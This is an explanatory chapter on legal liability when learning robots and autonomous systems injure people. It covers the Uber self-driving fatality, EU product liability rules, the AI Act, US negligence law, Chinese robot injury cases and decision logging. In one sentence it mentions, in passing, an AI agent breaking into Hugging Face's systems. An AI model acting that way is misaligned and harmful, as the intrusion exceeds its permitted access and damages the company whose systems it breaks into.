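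In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it lost track of where she was heading. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed braking for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

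The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could have reviewed video of its operators at work but rarely did, although inattention is a well-known problem in this kind of job.

| Party | What the NTSB found | What followed |
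|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Her distraction was the probable cause | She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little done about their inattention, all stemming from an inadequate safety culture | It settled with members of the family, and a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company |
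| Arizona's transport department | Insufficient oversight of testing | The NTSB advised the state to require a safety plan before it allowed tests |
| Herzberg | She crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | She died |

Matthias's argument doesn't fit this case well. People chose the one-second delay, disabled the brakes and assigned a single operator, and an engineer could have foreseen that someone would eventually cross that road in the dark away from a crosswalk. The NTSB readily identified responsible parties, but the criminal courts convicted only the operator, who had the least say over how the test worked.

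### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, in which public accounts stressed the operators' errors more than the design of the systems that had confused them.

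Vasquez fits the description in part. Uber gave her a long, dull task that people do badly, with no colleague to keep her alert, and its software sounded no alarm until about 0.2 seconds before the impact. But she was not watching the road. She would have fit the description fully if she had been watching and had still reacted too late.

But Vasquez was not watching the road, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard. Vasquez had real control of the car and neglected to use it, so it is hard to say the court blamed the wrong person. The stronger complaint is that only she was held criminally responsible, although other people had made her lapse more likely and more deadly.

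Anyone who supervises a learning agent could similarly be blamed for its actions. In the larger insulin trial, physicians adopted nearly every dose the system recommended. If one of those doses had killed a patient, the hospital could have correctly said that a doctor had approved it. When a doctor lacks the time, information or authority to refuse a dose, their approval mainly determines who takes the blame.

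## Who is legally liable

A court can order a company to pay for an injury without finding that anyone deserves blame. Suppose a company sells a man a home robot in March 2027. The robot keeps learning after the sale, and the company sends it new software every month. In June 2028, while a friend is visiting him, the robot tries a quicker way of turning with a tray, a movement no robot of that model has made before. Its arm hits the friend and breaks her wrist. She did not buy the robot and never agreed to take part in its training. Where the man lives determines whom she can sue and what she has to prove.

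### Strict liability in the European Union

In the EU, an injured person would probably sue the manufacturer under the national law that implements *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive replaces one from 1985 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, meaning a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care.

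The visitor has to prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage. She can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damaged belongings, even though someone else bought the robot. The company cannot limit its liability by contract. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent broke into, as happened to Hugging Face, would need another legal basis for its claim. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves.

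Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect. A broken wrist alone does not prove that the robot was defective, just as a cut does not prove that a kitchen knife was. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use the product, including lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so a "keep two metres away" sticker would not help the company much.

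If the learning software came from a supplier and was defective, the visitor could claim the full amount from either the supplier or the robot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer. A shop is liable only if she asks it to identify its supplier or a responsible company in the EU and it fails to do so within a month. The man only used the robot, so he is not liable under the directive, but she could sue him under national law if he had been careless. Her compensation could be reduced if she had been careless herself. A third person's carelessness would not reduce it, so if a child had pushed a defective robot off balance, the manufacturer would still owe her the full amount.

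### Behaviour learned after the sale

Article 7(2)(c) of the directive requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning after sale affects it. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This largely closes the financial side of the responsibility gap described in the previous section. The company pays for the harm because it chose to sell a machine whose actions it could not predict.

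Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product into circulation. For a learning robot this would be a strong defence, since the movement that broke the visitor's wrist did not exist in March 2027. The new directive keeps the defence but withdraws it when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, which includes software the manufacturer is able to update. A company that updates its robots every month therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that this one had no defect when it left the factory.

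A company that cut off all contact with its robots after selling them might get the defence back. The visitor could then reply that the learning rule was defective from the start, because it allowed untried movements within reach of people. That is probably the better description of the defect, because it identifies a design choice that engineers can examine. The turn with the tray was only one result of that choice.

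#### The Barcelona paper

In *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (2026), Guillem Izquierdo Grau, a law professor at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, examines the provision on learning products. Izquierdo Grau argues that control is the deciding factor, because a manufacturer that controls the product can correct what the product has learned. The paper describes several ways in which learning can go wrong: the product may learn from outdated or inaccurate data, its algorithm may choose badly between options, or it may perform a newly acquired function poorly. The visitor's accident fits the last description best.

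The paper's main criticism is of the directive's time limit. A claim expires ten years after the manufacturer first puts the product on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Suppose a company puts a robot on the market in March 2027 and keeps updating it until 2041, and the robot learns a dangerous movement in 2039. The right to claim would have expired in March 2037, even though the company still controlled the robot in 2039. Izquierdo Grau proposes starting the ten-year period when the product leaves the manufacturer's control, which in this example would protect people until 2051.

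The proposal would be fairer, but it conflicts with Article 17 of the directive, which starts the ten-year period on the date the product reaches the market. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, had suggested an amendment to relax the limit for damage from machine learning, but legislators did not adopt it. Izquierdo Grau also concedes that ten years may be enough for products that quickly become obsolete.

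The directive restarts the period after a substantial modification, and continuous learning can count as one. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a danger. A robot that learned to lift people when its makers had planned only for trays might qualify, but one that learned to turn faster with a tray would not if its makers had assessed that range of speeds.

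The paper's weakest argument is that the provision on continuous learning should cover only "generative AI". That label does not match the paper's intended distinction between systems that change after deployment and systems that do not. A chatbot generates text, but its underlying model may stay fixed between releases, while the HeartSteps algorithm updated its estimates every night and generates nothing. A court could adopt the distinction without the label.

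The argument also rests only on legal doctrine, since no court has yet applied the new rules. Izquierdo Grau reports that scholars disagree about how safe a learning product has to be. One proposal is to compare it with a human doing the same job, and another is to ask whether the manufacturer had a reasonable alternative. The choice could decide the visitor's case. If human carers injure visitors more often than the robot does, the robot might pass the first test. It could still fail the second if the company could have restricted new movements to times when nobody was nearby.

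### How the visitor could prove her case

Few people could explain why a neural network moved an arm. The directive gives the visitor help with this in two stages.

She must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a hospital report and the man's account of what happened. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The company may also have to create new documents that compile its records into a form she can understand.

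The court must then presume that the robot was defective if any of these conditions is met:

1. The company fails to disclose the evidence.
2. She shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
3. She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use.

When a robot's arm hits a seated guest, it looks like an obvious malfunction. The company might argue that the robot worked as designed, because it was designed to try new movements. That defense is risky because it gives the court reason to ask whether the design was safe.

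If none of the conditions applies and the case is still too technically difficult for her, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why it is hard to understand. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, so they do not fully reverse the burden of proof.

### The undiscoverable defect

Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone during that period, regardless of what the manufacturer's own engineers knew.

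The defence depends on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is the particular turn with the tray, the company may be right that nobody could have discovered it before June 2028. But if it is a learning rule that permits untested movements near people, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the danger in 2016, and later work offered shields, budgets and backup policies as remedies. The company's long control over the robot also counts against it, because the relevant knowledge includes everything scientists discovered during that time.

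Countries may also exclude or limit the defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's survey of national legislation, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. The company could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany on the same facts.

### Where the new rules apply

As first published, the directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to after 8 December, the date given in Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. The 1985 rules still govern older products, so two identical robots sold a day apart could fall under different rules, at least until one changes so much that a court treats it as a new product.

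Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the governing coalition announced in a press release that the law had passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

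The delay matters because a person generally can't sue a private company directly under a directive that her country has not implemented. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an Austrian court might not be able to read every new presumption into a statute from the 1980s. Most countries will probably have implemented the directive by the time of the visitor's accident in 2028.

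### Testing on people under the AI Act

Product liability applies after an injury. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates what companies do beforehand.

Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. In the earlier example, a robot tried a hold only on the man's steady days, and the good results could lead it to use the hold when he is unsteady. The article would require the robot's makers to address this. The article does not prohibit learning in use or limit how much harm a trial may cause.

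Article 60 allows companies to test certain high-risk systems on people before putting them on the market. The text adopted in 2024 covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and leaves AI in physical products to other laws. The company needs the authority's approval for a test plan, though 30 days without a response can count as approval. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A robot arm would have difficulty meeting that last condition, because if it hits someone, the blow can't be reversed.

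Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires participants in real-world tests to give informed consent beforehand. The company has to explain the purpose of the test, how long it will last and any inconvenience it may cause. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and the company must document their consent and give them a copy. The Act makes an exception for some law-enforcement cases where asking for consent would prevent the test.

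These rules protect people who take part in a test. The visitor only came for tea, so she probably would not count as a participant whose consent the company needed. The Act therefore leaves much of the problem of bystanders unsolved.

Article 57 establishes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. (These are legal arrangements, unlike the isolated computers described earlier.) A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage its experiments do to other people. Article 60 has a similar liability rule for tests outside a sandbox.

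But the Act leaves the basis of that liability to other laws. Under the product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. A company testing a prototype might try this defence, and the injured person would reply that commercial use in a home, even free of charge, counts as putting it into service. If the defence succeeded, the injured person would have to prove carelessness under national law.

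The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The new product directive provides some of this help, but only for claims about defective products, so it doesn't help the visitor sue a care agency that carelessly used a robot with no defect.

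The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, and the main duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation, which makes it the more important law for robots.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, number 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027, two months before the company in the example sells its robot. Its term for learning machines is machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". A manufacturer has to assess the dangers that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way it intends, and must meet three specific requirements:

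1. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
2. The machine must be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year.
3. It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The first requirement resembles a legal shield, but it would not necessarily have protected the visitor, because turning with a tray may be within both the robot's task and its movement space. How much the requirement protects people depends on how narrowly the manufacturer defines that task and space.

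Manufacturers need an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. This requirement gives them a reason to put a fixed shield around a learning agent, as in SARA shield, instead of letting the safety function itself learn.

The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, so whether it applies to a home robot depends partly on how regulators classify the robot. If it applies, a robot without the required means of recording would break a mandatory safety rule. Under the product directive, a court can presume a defect from such a breach, and the directive expressly gives missing logging equipment as an example.

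### Liability in the United States

If the man lived in the United States, the visitor would sue mainly under state law. She could claim negligence, product liability or both.

For negligence, she would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this caused her injury. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for the required care in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

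B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm.

The robot in the first section would be expected to injure people three to four times a year. At an illustrative $10,000 per injury, the expected harm is about $36,500 a year. Suppose the company could prevent 90% of the injuries by turning exploration off whenever someone was within reach, and that slower learning would cost it $3,000 a year. The precaution would prevent about $32,850 of harm a year, far more than it would cost, so omitting it would be negligent. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly, but a company that sets an exploration rate has often estimated the numbers.

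In a product liability claim, the visitor would most likely argue that the robot's design was defective. Many states require a claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. California's rule is more favourable to her, because once she shows that the design caused her injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks (*Barker v. Lull Engineering*, 1978). California has also allowed bystanders to bring such claims since 1969.

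American courts usually judge a design as it was at the time of sale. An injured visitor would therefore do best to argue that the learning rule was defective when the company sold it, or that the company was negligent in a later update. Reported cases give little guidance on robots that learn. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family, for example, so no court had to decide whether its software was a defective product.

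#### California's AB 316

A California law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The law removes one excuse but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The company can still argue that the robot did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument is close to Matthias's, and the same reply applies.

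#### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a procedure that suits learning systems well. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still normally need new clearance or approval.

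For a robot that lifts patients, a plan might let the company adjust lifting speed within a tested range, provided each new version passed the same tests on a simulator and a weighted dummy. The plan would not cover a movement that nobody had described. Similarly, the AI Act does not treat changes as substantial modifications if the company specified them in its original safety assessment.

An authorised plan doesn't determine who pays for an injury. If the company departed from the plan, the visitor would have useful evidence of carelessness. If the company followed it, her chances of winning a claim could depend on how the device reached the market. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that passed the FDA's strictest review (premarket approval). Manufacturers have much less protection from claims about devices that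 took the easier and more common route.

#### Federal proposals

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025 by Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a Senate bill from the same year, would instead protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers published certain information about those systems. Neither bill has become law, so a company selling the same robot in every state still faces different rules from state to state.

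### Robots that injured people in China

Robots have injured members of the public more recently in China. In October 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, reviewed several cases in *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (2026). The question in the headline is who is responsible when a delivery robot knocks down a child in a restaurant.

That case came from Chaozhou, in Guangdong province. In March 2024 a robot hit a running child under the age of four and cut the child's left brow. The family sued the restaurant for a little over 10,000 yuan. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child. The court held that the restaurant had not proved it took adequate safety measures, and that the child's guardian had also been careless. It ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss.

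In June 2026 a robot dog injured a two-year-old girl's forehead outside a shop in Wuhan. Her family said another child had been operating it. In Linyi, Shandong, a performing humanoid's leg struck a boy who had climbed over a safety cordon. The robot could not stop its routine once it had received the command, and the rental company paid all his medical costs, according to Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026).

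None of these reports describes a robot that had learned a new movement after sale, so the cases show how China assigns liability for robot injuries in general. Three rules from the Civil Code, China's main private-law statute, recur in the discussion. A person injured by a defective product can claim from its producer or its seller. The operator of a restaurant, shop or other public place is liable if it fails to take adequate safety measures. If a third person causes the injury, that person pays first, and an operator that failed to take those measures bears supplementary liability.

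In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. The guidance, as quoted in the People's Daily, confirms that producers and sellers are liable for harm from defective AI products. It also allows people to ask a court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves, which matters because companies hold the robots' operating logs. Zheng Fei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told the People's Daily that China should require better retention of accident data and consider adjusting the burden of proof when companies hold most of the evidence. The EU directive already adjusts the burden of proof in such cases.

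In practice, claims seem to fall mostly on whoever was running the robot. In November 2025, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the lip during a demonstration. Hu Shujuan (2026) interviewed the lawyer Luo Sikai about the case in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*. Luo said that the operating company would be directly liable if its employee had controlled the robot, and that the museum would have supplementary liability. The brand would owe nothing unless someone proved a defect. Luo added that police apportion fault after traffic accidents, but robot accidents often have no trusted third party to do this. The family and the museum took more than nine months to settle.

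This pattern fits a robot that kicks because an operator misjudged the distance, but it fits a learning robot less well because the operator may have had no influence over a new movement. In Hu's *机器人出事故谁担责？* (2026), a safety specialist from the testing company TÜV SÜD pointed out that a defect is also difficult to prove when several companies built the machine and its software. Another speaker at the same conference warned against simply passing responsibility to the person nearest the machine, a problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

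The visitor was in a private home, so the rules for public places would not help her. She would have to claim from the producer or the seller, and Chinese law is less favourable to her than the new EU rules. Under the Product Quality Law, a producer is not liable if it proves that the defect did not exist when the product was put into circulation, or that the scientific knowledge of the time was insufficient to detect it. The company could argue that the robot learned the movement fifteen months later. Her best answer would again be that the defect was in the original learning rule. Producers must also warn customers or recall products when they discover a defect after sale, so she could ask what the company had learned from its other robots.

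### Who pays and what the visitor must prove

| | European Union, new rules | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would usually pay | Manufacturer, or an importer if the manufacturer is abroad | Manufacturer or seller, or anyone whose carelessness contributed | Producer or seller for a defect; operator or venue for carelessness |
| What she must prove | Injury, defect and causal link, with presumptions to help her | Injury and causal link, plus a defect or carelessness | Injury, causal link and a defect, or an operator's failure to take care |
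| Movement learned after sale | Manufacturer stays liable for defects while it controls the software | She must usually blame the original design or a careless update | Producer can argue that the defect arose later |
| Defect nobody could have discovered | A defence in most countries | Varies by state | A defence for the producer |
| Access to company records | Court-ordered disclosure once her claim is plausible | Broad exchange of evidence before trial | Court can collect evidence that she cannot |

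The EU's new rules, as written, are the most favourable to her, mainly because the company can't blame what the robot learned after it left the factory. She may still get more money under American law, since juries can award large sums for pain and suffering. In China, she would probably get compensation most easily if the company paid voluntarily, as the rental company did in Linyi.

### Records of which policy acted, and why

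In all three systems, the company will want to show what the robot was doing when it broke the visitor's wrist. The robot may have been exploring, acting on a wrong reward, or misjudging an unfamiliar room. A video of the accident can't show which, but the following records could.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the policy, and the data and updates that produced it | Whether the movement came from the company's software or from learning in the home |
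| Sensor readings and the robot's estimate of where people were | Whether it had detected the visitor |
| Available actions, with their probabilities, estimated rewards and estimated safety costs | Whether it was exploring, and how dangerous it judged the movement to be |
| Decisions by the shield or backup policy | Whether the safety system checked the movement, and why it passed |
| Exploration settings, test results and the names of those who approved them | Whether people had taken reasonable care |
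| Human corrections, warnings and earlier near misses | Whether anyone already knew of the danger |

If the log shows that the robot gave its usual turn a probability of 97% and the new turn it took 1%, it was almost certainly exploring. If it gave the new turn 97%, its policy had learned to rate that movement as the best available, and investigators should look for a bad reward or a wrong estimate. With Thompson sampling, the log must also include the random values the robot drew, because the action with the highest draw may not have the highest average estimate. Engineers could then rerun the saved policy on the same inputs and check that it produces the same movement.

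Storing this information need not be expensive. At 1,000 decisions a day and 2 kilobytes per decision, a robot would produce about 730 megabytes a year. Continuous video at a modest 1 megabit per second would produce about 4 terabytes a year and record everything that happened in the man's living room. A company could keep the decision log for years and save video only from the minutes around a collision or near miss.

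The legal minimum periods for keeping logs are too short for injury lawsuits. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, and the Machinery Regulation requires a year for logs of safety decisions. Both laws are meant more for regulators than for injured people. Under the directive, the visitor has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. A company that deleted its logs after a year might not be failing to disclose evidence, because it would no longer have the logs. But it would struggle to prove a defence or to rebut a presumption that the robot was defective. In the United States, a company that deletes records once a lawsuit is foreseeable can face penalties. If it meant to deprive the visitor of the records, the judge can tell the jury that it may assume they were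 unfavourable to the company.

Good records can also prove the visitor's case. If the company's log shows that the robot had detected her within reach, estimated a high risk and still tried the movement because the exploration settings allowed it, the log will document a design defect.
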